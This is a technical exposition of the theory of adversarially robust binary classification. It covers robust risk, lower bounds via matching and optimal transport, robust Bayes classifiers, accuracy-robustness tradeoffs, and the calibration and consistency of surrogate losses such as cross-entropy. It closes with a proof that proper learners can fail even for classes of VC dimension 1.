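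The flat stretch occurs because the inputs are uniformly distributed, so moving the threshold protects as many inputs on one side as it exposes on the other. Suppose instead that three quarters of the inputs lie below 0.5 and one quarter above, spread evenly within each half. The true threshold still has a robust risk of 0.2, of which 0.15 comes from inputs with label −. Moving the threshold to 0.6 protects all of those inputs and reduces the robust risk to 0.1, but raises the 0-1 risk from 0 to 0.05. A threshold of 0.6 now minimizes the robust risk, while 0.5 still minimizes the 0-1 risk.

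### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Suppose D assigns probability 1/2 to each of two examples, 0.45 with label − and 0.55 with label +. The threshold at 0.5 labels both correctly, but the adversary can move either one to 0.5, so every classifier fails on at least one and has a robust risk of at least 1/2. If the probabilities are p and 1 − p, the lowest possible robust risk is the smaller of the two.

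Bhagoji and colleagues turned this observation into an exact formula. Two examples in a finite sample are linked if they have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. No classifier can withstand the adversary on both of them. If a group of examples contains no links, some classifier withstands the adversary on all of them, because it can give each altered input the label of the examples that can reach it. The lowest possible number of robust errors is thus the smallest number of examples whose removal leaves no links. By a theorem of König and Egerváry, this equals the size of a maximum matching, which is the largest set of links in which no example appears twice. In the five-point sample the only link is between 0.44 and 0.58, so the minimum is one error, which RERM attains.

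For whole distributions, the counterpart of matching is optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Assume that the two labels are equally common. Pair all the probability mass of one class with that of the other, at a cost of 0 wherever the perturbation sets of the paired inputs overlap and 1 wherever they do not. If C is the lowest possible average cost, then the lowest robust risk of any classifier is

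(1 − C)/2.

In the uniform threshold example, the overlapping pairs x and x + 0.2 from the previous section match 40% of each class and add nothing to C. Every remaining pair adds to C, so C = 0.6 and the lowest robust risk is 0.2. The thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore optimal among all functions, not just thresholds. For a restricted class H, the formula still gives a lower bound.

Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the minimum for real images, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The adversary could make changes within an ℓ2 ball. Their adversarially trained networks did worse than the minimum, and the gap grew with the radius, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging at radii above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Overlap between the classes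 in these samples therefore explains only part of the networks' errors. The minimum for the full distributions may be higher, though, since a larger sample can contain close pairs that a smaller one misses.

A robust Bayes classifier (many papers write "adversarial Bayes classifier") is a classifier with the lowest robust risk of all functions. Without an adversary, one can find the best classifier by choosing the more probable label at each x. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, explain that this fails for the robust loss because the loss at x depends on the labels chosen for all the points in the ball around x, so one cannot choose them separately. It is not obvious that a best classifier exists, but they prove that one does if U(x) is a closed norm ball and at least one of the two classes has a probability density.

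There may be more than one robust Bayes classifier, as the thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6 show. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, considers two classes whose inputs are normally distributed on the real line with equal variances. The robust Bayes classifier is essentially unique if the adversary's radius is less than half the distance between the means. At any larger radius, the adversary can centre both distributions at the midpoint, making them identical. If the classes are equally common, both constant classifiers are then optimal, with a robust risk of 1/2.

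The lowest robust risk can also jump after a tiny change in the data. If two equally likely examples at 0.4 and 0.6 have opposite labels, the minimum is 1/2, because the adversary can move both to the same point. If the second example is at 0.601 instead, the adversary can no longer do this and the minimum is zero. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) has a similar example with three classes, in which the minimum jumps between 1/3 and 2/3.

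### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Making a classifier more robust need not make it less accurate on unaltered inputs, although many papers report that it does. In the uniform threshold example, the true threshold minimises both the robust risk and the 0-1 risk. RERM may still return 0.6, but only because of how it breaks ties. If the distribution is robustly realizable and x always belongs to U(x), there is no conflict, because a classifier with zero robust risk also has zero 0-1 risk.

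In the lopsided version of the example, minimising the 0-1 risk conflicts with minimising the robust risk, even with a richer hypothesis class. Any classifier with zero 0-1 risk gives the correct label at almost every input. The adversary can then fool it on almost every input between 0.4 and 0.6, so its robust risk is at least 0.2, while the threshold at 0.6 has a robust risk of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues cite a related result by Dobriban and colleagues (2023), who found that it may be impossible to minimise both risks at once when classes with normally distributed inputs have unequal sizes.

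Conflicts also arise when many weak features together make a classifier accurate. In one case that Bhagoji and colleagues solved exactly, the two classes are equally common, and each coordinate of the input is an independent normal variable with variance 1. Its mean is μ_i under label + and −μ_i under label −. An adversary who can shift every coordinate by β effectively reduces each positive μ_i to μ_i − β, or to 0 if μ_i is smaller than β. Suppose one coordinate has μ_i = 1, a hundred others have μ_i = 0.3, and β = 0.4. Their formulas then give:

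| Classifier | 0-1 risk | Robust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights each coordinate by its mean | 0.08% | 78% |
| Uses only the strong coordinate | 16% | 27% |

The classifier in each row is optimal among all classifiers for one of the two losses. The weak coordinates are very informative together, but the adversary can reverse them all. If the adversary is instead limited to an ℓ2 ball, which matches the shape of these distributions, the same classifier is optimal for both losses.

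*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also proves that, with unlimited data, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount in some of the settings it studies and not at all in others.

Small regions with their own label are another source of conflict between the two losses. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the adversary can move each input by up to 0.1, and the true label is − everywhere except on a stretch of length 0.1 in the middle. The true labelling fails on that stretch and for 0.1 on either side, so its robust risk is 0.3. A classifier that always outputs − fails only on the stretch, so its 0-1 risk and robust risk are both 0.1. Zhang and colleagues call the choice between these classifiers "erase or retain". If the probability of label + crosses 1/2 many times, the choice arises at each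 crossing, and the unavoidable increase in risk from the adversary can shrink more slowly than the radius does, even for someone who knows D. They also found attack sizes at which any learner with the optimal rate for the 0-1 risk has a suboptimal rate for the robust risk.

Some of the best-known conflicts between robustness and accuracy depend on restricting the class of classifiers. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, point out that the example Tsipras and colleagues constructed is for linear classifiers. A later example by Preetum Nakkiran, who suggested that robustness is at odds with simplicity rather than with accuracy, is also for linear classifiers. Morris and colleagues allowed the classifier to be any function. They proved that, within any bounded region, a robust Bayes classifier differs from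 the ordinary one only near the ordinary one's boundary. The differences lie within a distance of order ε of that boundary if it is smooth, or of order √ε if it has corners, where ε is the adversary's radius. This result requires the more probable label to change cleanly at the boundary.

This result is reassuring for small radii, but the constant in the smooth case typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The result is consistent with the examples above, where the adversary's changes are large compared with the features or regions they erase. So on some distributions every classifier must give up some accuracy to be as robust as possible, but no theorem shows this for every distribution. Showing it for a particular collection of images would require an argument about those images, since a loss of accuracy after adversarial training may also come from the training method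 or from too little data.

### Whether the robust risk is well defined

The robust risk is the probability of drawing an example on which the adversary can succeed, which is defined only if the set of such examples is measurable. Let A be the set of inputs that h labels +, and let U(x) be a ball of radius ε. The adversary succeeds on an input with label − if it lies within ε of A. The set of all points within ε of A is a union of balls, one for each point of A. A countable union of measurable sets is measurable, but A is usually uncountable. Awasthi and colleagues cite constructions of two measurable sets for which the set of all sums a + b, with a in the first set and b in the second, is not measurable.

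Montasser and colleagues assume that the losses are measurable. Besides their condition on U, Hanneke and Shaeiri assume that the largest and smallest values of their learner's scores over U(x) are measurable, and they note that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee this. Morris and colleagues use open balls, which exclude their edges, because any union of open balls is an open set and therefore measurable.

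Awasthi and colleagues keep the edges of the perturbation balls but work with universally measurable sets. A set is universally measurable if every finite measure on the standard (Borel) sets assigns it a size, once the measure is extended to give size zero to every subset of a set of size zero. They proved that enlarging a universally measurable set by a closed ball gives another one. Measurability is not a concern for digital images of a fixed size, because there are only finitely many.

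### Computing the loss is a search problem

Computing the 0-1 loss on an example takes one run of the classifier, while computing the robust loss requires determining whether U(x) contains an input that the classifier gets wrong. This is easy for thresholds, because checking the two ends of the interval is enough. A linear classifier with an ℓ∞ ball needs only a single calculation, because the signs of the weights determine the worst perturbation.

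Neural networks usually have no such shortcut. A 784-pixel image has 2^784, or about 10^236, possible alterations even if every pixel must be raised or lowered by the full radius. Researchers therefore search with heuristic attacks. Finding one successful alteration proves that the robust loss is 1, but a search that finds none may have missed one, so Bhagoji and colleagues treat the losses they measured for their trained networks as lower bounds. Hanneke and Shaeiri list many defences that later attacks broke.

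The alternative is a certificate, a proof that no alteration within some distance of x fools the classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative, so the distance they guarantee may be much smaller than the one the classifier withstands. Much of the learning theory avoids this difficulty by giving the learner a perfect attack oracle, which finds a successful alteration whenever one exists and otherwise certifies that none does.

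Even if checking one classifier took no computation, RERM would still have to find the best classifier in H. Frank notes that minimising the empirical robust risk is computationally intractable, as is minimising the number of ordinary errors. Practical learning algorithms therefore minimise a surrogate loss, which is easier to optimise.

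## Replacing the robust loss with one that can be minimised

A neural network computes a real-valued score f(x), and the classifier outputs + if the score is positive and − otherwise. Training algorithms adjust the network's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. The 0-1 loss gives them no direction, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no predicted labels. The robust loss has the same problem.

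Surrogate losses avoid this by depending on the score itself. They have the form φ(y·f(x)). The label y now takes the values +1 and −1, so the product y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right and larger when it is more confident. The function φ falls continuously as the margin grows. Two common choices are

- the logistic loss, φ(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α)), and
- the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(0, 1 − α).

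Both are convex, meaning a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Neural networks are usually trained with cross-entropy, which for two labels is the logistic loss applied to the difference between the network's two scores.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a surrogate is usually an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so a surrogate risk near zero guarantees an error rate near zero. (The logistic loss is an upper bound once divided by ln 2.) But if the labels are noisy, or the adversary always succeeds on some examples, the surrogate risk cannot get near zero. It is then unclear whether minimising the surrogate risk also minimises the error rate.

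The robust version of the surrogate loss is

sup over z in U(x) of φ(y·f(z)).

Since φ is decreasing, this equals φ at the smallest margin in U(x). Adversarial training tries to minimise its average over the training sample.

An attack that maximises cross-entropy fools the classifier whenever that is possible if there are two labels, but may fail to if there are three or more. Suppose U(x) contains two inputs. At the first, the network gives the correct label probability 0.4 and the other two labels 0.3 each. At the second, it gives the correct label 0.45 and the others 0.5 and 0.05. Only the second input fools the classifier, but cross-entropy is higher at the first (0.92 against 0.80). Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, credit Robey and colleagues (2024) with showing that this can happen.

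### The worst case for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x, there is a formula for the smallest margin. Suppose the adversary may add any s with ‖s‖ ≤ γ. The margin becomes

y·(w·x) + y·(w·s).

The adversary can reduce the second term to −γ‖w‖*, where the dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest value of w·s over all s with ‖s‖ ≤ 1. The smallest margin is therefore

y·f(x) − γ‖w‖*.

The dual norm is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 ball and the sum of the absolute values of the weights for an ℓ∞ ball. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and an input with label + has score 0.5, an adversary with γ = 0.1 can reduce the margin to 0.4 with an ℓ2 ball and to 0.36 with an ℓ∞ ball.

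Multiplying w by a positive number changes no labels, so one can choose ‖w‖* = 1. Counting a score of exactly 0 as an error, the robust loss is then

1[y·f(x) ≤ γ].

In other words, the classifier has to be right by a margin of more than γ.

The robust surrogate becomes φ(y·f(x) − γ), which is the same curve shifted right by γ. Without the normalisation, the robust logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−y·(w·x) + γ‖w‖*)). *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses this reduction for ℓ2 attacks. The loss is convex in w, so an algorithm can minimise it efficiently, but the resulting classifier need not have a low robust risk.

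### Calibration and consistency

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it also minimises the loss it replaces. More exactly, for any distribution, if the surrogate risk of a sequence of score functions approaches its lowest possible value, then their risk under the original loss must also approach its own lowest value. Both lowest values are taken over the same set of functions, which may be all functions or a hypothesis class.

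Calibration is the corresponding requirement at a single input x. Let η be the probability that x has label +. A score α at x has conditional surrogate risk

C(η, α) = η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α).

The surrogate is calibrated if, for every x and η, scores that nearly minimise C also nearly minimise the expected original loss at x.

For the ordinary 0-1 loss and unrestricted functions, the two properties are equivalent, because one can choose the score at each input separately. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss has both properties exactly when it has a negative slope at 0, as the logistic and hinge losses do.

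With a restricted class, a calibrated loss may be inconsistent even without an adversary. An example is the lopsided threshold problem, in which three quarters of the inputs lie below 0.5, with the class of scores x − t for every real t. The threshold at 0.5 makes no errors, but its average hinge loss is 0.75. The average hinge loss reaches its minimum, 0.42, at t = 4/3, which labels every input − and gets a quarter of the labels wrong. The hinge loss is calibrated here because some t gives any desired score at any one input, but changing t changes the scores at all inputs together.

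### Why convex losses fail for linear classifiers

Now let the adversary have γ = 0.1, and consider a normalised linear classifier at an input whose two labels are equally likely. If the score is between −0.1 and 0.1, the adversary succeeds whichever label comes up, so the expected robust loss is 1. If the score is further from 0, the adversary succeeds only for one label, so the expected loss is 1/2. The surrogates behave as follows:

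| Score | Expected robust loss | Logistic loss | Sigmoid loss, shifted by 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.598 |

The logistic loss is lowest at a score of 0, where the robust loss is highest. Every convex loss φ has this defect, because the sum φ(α) + φ(−α) is convex and symmetric around 0, so no score makes the sum lower than a score of 0 does. Shifting the curve by γ to account for the adversary leaves it convex, so the defect remains.

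Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) used this argument in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* to prove that no convex loss is calibrated for the robust loss over linear classifiers. They also found non-convex losses that are calibrated. For a class of bounded, decreasing losses, they proved that a loss is calibrated exactly when φ(α) + φ(−α) is strictly larger at α = γ than at every α above γ, up to 1, the largest possible score in their setting. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^(α−β)) meets this condition for every shift β > 0. The ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as α goes from β − 1 to β + 1, meets it if β is between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Without a shift, both losses fail because φ(α) + φ(−α) is always 1.

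Convex losses can be calibrated if no input has nearly balanced labels. The logistic loss's conditional risk is lowest at the score ln(η/(1 − η)), which is more than γ from 0 when |2η − 1| > tanh(γ/2). For γ = 0.1, this condition excludes only values of η from 0.475 to 0.525. For the hinge loss, it is enough that η stays a fixed distance from 1/2, however small.

Bao and colleagues compared four losses on pairs of handwritten digits, 0 against each other digit, with γ = 0.1. The average robust error was 26% to 32% with the logistic loss, 7% to 23% with the hinge loss and 3% to 23% with the ramp loss. The sigmoid loss did worse than the hinge loss on seven of the nine pairs, although it is calibrated and the hinge loss is not. The ramp loss was not calibrated either, because its shift was 0.5 and calibration requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1. The results are therefore weak evidence that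 calibration matters in practice.

### The step from calibration to consistency

The original version of Bao and colleagues' paper stated that calibrated losses are also consistent. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) proved this false in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. No continuous function of the margin, convex or not, is consistent for the robust loss over linear classifiers if the distribution can be anything. The same holds for the robust surrogates, since φ(y·f(x) − γ) is itself a continuous function of the margin. Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement and rewrote the paper, which had also used a wrong definition of calibration, but their theorem about convex losses still held.

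An experiment by Awasthi and colleagues shows what goes wrong. Inputs lie uniformly on a circle of radius 1, and γ is about 0.71. Every input in the right half has label +, and every input in the lower left quarter has label −. In the upper left quarter, the label is − with probability 3/4. The best linear classifier has w pointing at 45 degrees, into the upper right quarter, and a robust risk of 0.500. The whole upper left quarter lies within γ of its decision boundary, so those inputs count as errors whatever their labels are. A surrogate loss still falls if the scores there become more negative. Minimising the hinge, logistic, ramp or sigmoid loss turned w to about 8 degrees. The robust risk rose to about 0.526, a small increase that more data would not remove.

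Awasthi and colleagues also proved positive results. A calibrated loss is consistent for a given distribution if

- some classifiers in the class have a robust risk of zero or arbitrarily close to it, and
- the lowest surrogate risk in the class is as low as that of any function at all.

Both conditions matter. In a second experiment, the inputs with each label lay on a line segment, and one linear classifier had zero robust risk at γ = 0.1. The ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated, but they led to classifiers with a robust risk of about 8%, because no linear classifier came close to the lowest surrogate risk of an unrestricted function. The ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins and falls linearly to 0 at a chosen margin ρ, led to the classifier with zero robust risk when ρ was somewhat larger than γ.

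For neural networks with one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues proved that the robust version of a decreasing convex loss is not calibrated. The robust ρ-margin loss is calibrated if the output weights can be arbitrarily large, and it is consistent under conditions like the two above.

### Convex losses with unrestricted functions

The theorem against all continuous losses depends on the limits of linear classifiers. Large networks can represent far more functions, so the case where f can be any function also matters.

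Convex losses still fail when, for example, both labels are equally likely and the inputs with each label are spread uniformly over the same ball of radius γ. The lowest possible robust risk is 1/2, which a constant classifier attains. Let f_n be −1/n at the centre of the ball and 1/n everywhere else. The adversary can move any input to the centre or to a point off the centre, so it can make f_n misclassify every example, and the robust risk is 1.

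The smallest margin is always −1/n, so the robust surrogate risk is φ(−1/n). For the logistic loss, this is 0.744 at n = 10 and 0.698 at n = 100, and it approaches ln 2 (about 0.693). No function has a robust surrogate risk below ln 2 on this distribution, so the surrogate risk of f_n approaches its minimum while the robust risk stays at 1. Meunier and colleagues used this distribution in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022), where they proved that no convex loss is consistent for the robust loss.

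Some non-convex losses are consistent for every distribution. Let C*(η) be the lowest value of C(η, α) over all scores α. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that a loss is consistent for the robust loss, over all functions and distributions, exactly when

C*(1/2) < φ(0).

This means that when the labels are evenly split, some score must have a strictly lower expected loss than a score of 0. For convex losses the two sides are equal, so the condition fails. The ρ-margin loss satisfies it, with C*(1/2) = 1/2 and φ(0) = 1. On the ball, f_n has a ρ-margin risk of 1, while a constant score of ρ has a risk of 1/2, so the risk of f_n is at least 1/2 above the minimum.

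Convex losses also fail on the uniform threshold example, which seems less contrived than the ball. Let f_n be −n below 0.4, 1/n from 0.4 to 0.5, −1/n from 0.5 to 0.6, and n above 0.6. These functions mislabel every input between 0.4 and 0.6, and the adversary can fool them on almost every input from 0.3 to 0.7, so their robust risk is 0.4, twice the minimum. But as n grows, their robust logistic risk approaches 0.4·ln 2, or about 0.277, and no function can have a robust logistic risk below that value. This is because, for x between 0.3 and 0.5, the adversary can move x and x + 0.2 to the same point. The labels are then evenly split for 40% of the probability, and the average logistic loss there is at least ln 2.

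### Uniqueness of the robust Bayes classifier

Convex losses fail only on some distributions. In the threshold example, the failure is related to several thresholds being robust Bayes classifiers. Frank showed that this pattern is general.

Let A and B be the sets of inputs that two robust Bayes classifiers label +. The two classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set that contains A ∩ B and lies inside A ∪ B also gives a robust Bayes classifier. The robust Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all robust Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense, so that they differ only where the choice of label does not affect the robust risk. The thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 are not equivalent, because the classifier with reversed labels between 0.4 and 0.6 meets both set conditions but has a robust risk of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

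Frank's theorem applies when the inputs have a probability density and the perturbation sets are norm balls. Under these conditions, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent for the robust loss on a given distribution if and only if the robust Bayes classifier for that distribution is unique up to degeneracy.

According to Frank's *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), the robust Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some best attack on the robust risk leaves zero probability on inputs with evenly split labels. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) provides part of the theory behind this result by showing that the lowest robust surrogate risk equals the highest value the adversary can force by moving the inputs before the learner chooses f.

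In the uniform threshold example, the best attack makes + and − equally likely everywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. In the lopsided version, the same attack makes − three times as likely as + there. The robust Bayes classifier is then unique, with its threshold at 0.6, and convex losses are consistent. Any imbalance between the two halves, however slight, has this effect.

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that the robust classifier is unique for two classes whose inputs have densities and connected supports, meaning that each class occupies a single unbroken region. The theorem does not cover norm balls, because it assumes that the adversary's penalty varies regularly with distance, whereas a norm ball allows every move up to the radius without penalty and forbids all others. With a norm ball, the uniform threshold example has many robust Bayes classifiers, even though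 it satisfies the theorem's assumptions about the data.

### How fast the robust risk falls

Consistency describes a limit and does not determine how small the surrogate risk must be to make the robust risk small. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proved the first bounds relating the two risks for the convex losses common in adversarial training. Below, the excess of a risk is the amount by which it exceeds its lowest value over all functions.

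The simplest bound applies when the lowest robust risk is zero. If the adversary can fool f on an example, the smallest margin is at most 0, so the robust surrogate loss is at least φ(0). Averaging over examples gives

robust risk ≤ (robust surrogate risk)/φ(0).

For the logistic loss, the factor 1/φ(0) is 1.44.

When the lowest robust risk is not zero, the bound depends on how close to even the adversary can make the labels. Suppose that, after some best attack on the surrogate risk, the probability of label + is always at least a away from 1/2. Frank proved that the excess robust risk is then at most

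2.62/(φ(0) − C*(1/2 − a))

times the excess robust surrogate risk, provided the denominator is positive. In the lopsided threshold example, a is 1/4 and the factor for the logistic loss is about 20. If 51% of the inputs lie below 0.5 and 49% above, a is 0.01 and the factor is about 13,000. Convex losses are still consistent in that case, but the bound is of little practical use. For the ρ-margin loss, one can set a = 0 and get a factor of 5.24 for every distribution, and a separate argument for that loss reduces it to 1.

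A third bound covers distributions where the attacked labels come arbitrarily close to an even split but are almost never exactly even. It weakens as more probability lies near the even split. For two equally common normal distributions with the same variance, the bound weakens as the radius approaches half the distance between the means, and fails when the radius reaches it. Frank leaves open whether any of these bounds is the best possible.

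### What this means for cross-entropy training

Cross-entropy is convex in the network's scores, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes, though not in its weights. With two labels, it is therefore among the losses that fail on some distributions, even with unlimited data, an unrestricted network and a perfect attack. But it is consistent on several natural ones:

- distributions where some classifier has zero robust risk, for example because the two classes are more than twice the radius apart,
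- two normal distributions on the real line with equal variances, if the radius is less than half the distance between the means, and
- two normal distributions on the line with the same mean and different variances, at any radius.

Frank constructed a distribution on which the robust Bayes classifier is not unique at any positive radius, although the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. Whether a small enough radius guarantees uniqueness for smooth distributions is an open problem, and there is no general method for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension. So nobody knows whether cross-entropy is consistent for a typical collection of images. This also limits how far Morris and colleagues' result applies to trained networks. They showed that robust Bayes classifiers stay close to the ordinary decision boundary, but their proof is for exact minimisers of the robust risk, which a network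 trained with cross-entropy may not approach.

Real networks can also represent only some functions, and their training stops short of the minimum, so consistency over all functions does not show how well they perform. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves bounds for particular hypothesis classes, using smoothed robust versions of losses from the cross-entropy family. These bounds contain an extra term, the minimizability gap, which measures how much worse the best loss within the class is than the loss from choosing the best score separately at each input. If the gap is large, a low excess surrogate risk guarantees little about the robust loss.

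Comparing two trained networks by their robust cross-entropy can also be misleading. Suppose one network's smallest margin is 0.01 on every example, so the adversary never succeeds, and its average loss is 0.688. Another has a smallest margin of −0.001 on 99% of examples and a very large one on the rest. Its average loss is slightly lower, at 0.687, but the adversary fools it on 99% of examples. Le and colleagues proved that such reversals can occur at every positive radius. The only losses that always rank classifiers by robust error are the 0-1 loss and versions of it that are rescaled or shifted by a constant for each label. They also found pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 for which cross-entropy and classification error gave opposite rankings under attack, though their adversary had a budget for the whole data set instead of a fixed limit per image.

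## Why the learner cannot always choose from its own class

Training with cross-entropy can fail because cross-entropy is only a stand-in for the robust loss. A learner that carries out RERM exactly avoids this problem, but Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that its classifier may still have a high robust risk, even if H has VC dimension 1 and contains a classifier with zero robust risk. Every other proper learner also fails for the class and perturbation map in their proof.

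### The robust loss class

The usual argument for RERM applies uniform convergence to robust losses instead of ordinary ones. Each classifier h in H has a robust loss function, which assigns 0 or 1 to each labelled example (x, y). The robust loss class is the set of these functions. It shatters a set of examples if, for every way of dividing them into two groups, some h in H has robust loss 0 on one group and 1 on the other. Let D be the VC dimension of the robust loss class.

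If D is finite, the earlier uniform convergence bound holds with D in place of d, so a sample of order (D + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for RERM to come within ε of the lowest robust risk in H.

For the 0-1 loss, this argument needs only a finite d, because the loss class and the hypothesis class have the same VC dimension. A finite d would also be enough if the adversary had to choose one replacement φ(x) for each input x before seeing the classifier. As Montasser points out in his 2026 proof, the errors that members of H make at the points φ(x) form a class of VC dimension at most d. But the adversary chooses after seeing h, so different classifiers can fail at different points of the same perturbation set. This can make D much larger than d.

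### Two points and four classifiers

In a small example, the inputs 0.2 and 0.8 both have label +, and the adversary can move each by up to 0.1. The perturbation sets are the intervals from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.9, which do not overlap. The class contains four classifiers, one for each string of two bits, where a 1 means that the classifier fails on the corresponding input. For each input it fails on, a classifier has a private point in that input's perturbation set, which it labels − and all the other classifiers label +. Every classifier labels all remaining points +.

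| Classifier | Points labelled − | Robust loss on (0.2, +) | Robust loss on (0.8, +) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h00 | none | 0 | 0 |
| h10 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| h01 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| h11 | 0.25 and 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

All four patterns of robust loss appear, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples. The hypothesis class cannot shatter any two inputs. Shattering them would require one classifier that labels both − and another that labels only one of them −. The only two inputs that any classifier labels − together are 0.25 and 0.85, and no classifier labels just one of those −. The hypothesis class therefore has VC dimension 1.

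The same construction works for m inputs with disjoint perturbation sets. The class has 2^m classifiers, and each perturbation set contains 2^(m−1) private points, one for each classifier that fails there. No two classifiers share a private point, so d is still 1, but D is m. With m = 20, the class has 1,048,576 classifiers and each perturbation set has 524,288 private points, which fit into an interval.

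This gap removes the usual justification for RERM but does not prove that RERM fails, because a finite D is sufficient for learning but not generally necessary. The class above also contains h00, which outputs + everywhere and is never wrong on these examples, so a learner that always returned h00 would succeed.

### Why every proper learner fails

Montasser and colleagues therefore left that classifier out. For a learner that sees m examples, they took 3m inputs with disjoint perturbation sets and kept only the classifiers that fail on exactly m of them. The distribution is uniform over a subset of 2m inputs, all labelled +. The one classifier in the class with zero robust risk fails on exactly the m inputs that never occur, so the learner has to work out which inputs those are.

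With m = 1, the inputs could be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the class has three classifiers, each of which fails on a different input. The distribution gives probability 1/2 to each of two inputs. If the single example is 0.2, the learner can avoid the classifier that fails on 0.2, but it must return one that fails on 0.5 or 0.8. One of these inputs occurs half the time and the other never occurs, and the learner cannot tell which from its sample. If the distribution was chosen at random, the learner's robust risk is 1/2 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is 1/4.

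The calculation for larger m is similar. The sample contains at most m different inputs, so at least 2m remain unseen. If the distribution is chosen at random from those of this kind, each unseen input is in its support with probability at least 1/2. Every classifier in the class fails on m inputs. The learner's best choice is a classifier that fails only on unseen inputs, but on average at least m/2 of those inputs are in the support. Each has probability 1/(2m), so the expected robust risk is at least 1/4.

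Since this is an average over distributions, at least one distribution gives the learner an expected robust risk of 1/4 or more. Let p be the probability that the robust risk exceeds 1/8. The robust risk is at most 1, so its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. This can reach 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7. So for every proper learner there is a distribution on which its robust risk after m examples exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

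An improper learner can still solve this problem without seeing any data. It can return the constant classifier that outputs + everywhere, which has zero robust risk on all these distributions. This classifier is not in the class, because every member labels m private points −. The majority vote of any three different members is also this constant classifier, because no two members share a private point. Without an adversary, the problem is trivial even for a proper learner, because every member of the class labels all 3m unaltered inputs correctly.

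### One class that defeats every sample size

So far the class depends on m, and a learner with more examples could learn it. To get a single class that no proper learner can learn, Montasser and colleagues combined the classes for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each class has its own block of 3m inputs, and the perturbation sets of all inputs across all blocks are disjoint. The classifiers from one block label the original inputs of every other block as −, so they fail on every example there. A learner facing a distribution on block m therefore gains nothing by choosing a classifier from another block.

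The combined class still has VC dimension 1. For example, no hypothesis labels two private points from different blocks both −, or two original inputs from different blocks both +. But for every m, a proper learner with m samples fails on some distribution over block m. No sample size is therefore sufficient for ε = 1/8 and δ = 1/10, so the class is not properly learnable.

This failure applies to guarantees that cover all distributions at once. On any single distribution in the construction, RERM eventually succeeds, because once the sample contains every input that can occur, only the right classifier has no robust errors. Block 100 has 200 such inputs, and seeing them all takes 1,176 examples on average. That average grows without limit as the blocks get larger.

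### What the theorem does and does not imply

The theorem applies to RERM, to minimising any surrogate loss over H, and to versions of either with a complexity penalty, because all of these return a member of H. Better optimisation would not help, and neither would a surrogate that is consistent for the robust loss. In ordinary learning, by contrast, ERM succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension.

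The perturbation sets in the proof are ordinary balls, but the class is unusual because its members output + throughout a block except at isolated points scattered among the inputs. A neural network's score varies continuously, so a network that labels a point − must also label a small region around it −. The construction also works with tiny intervals in place of the isolated points, so continuity alone does not rule it out. However, the hard blocks depend on the class leaving out a constant classifier, which typical network architectures can represent. A similar proof for networks would need a distribution whose natural solution is some other function that the architecture cannot represent. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether any network class of practical interest has such a gap between proper and improper learning.

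### Classes where RERM is enough

For thresholds with an adversary who moves inputs by up to 0.1, D is 1. A threshold t fails on an example (x, +) if t is above x − 0.1, and on (x, −) if t is at most x + 0.1. Each example divides the possible values of t at one point. Two examples divide them into at most three ranges, too few for all four patterns of loss. RERM therefore learns thresholds, and it had trouble with the five-point sample earlier only because the sample was too small.

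Linear classifiers with norm balls are almost as simple. As the previous section showed, the classifier with weights w fails on (x, y) exactly when

w·(yx) ≤ γ‖w‖*.

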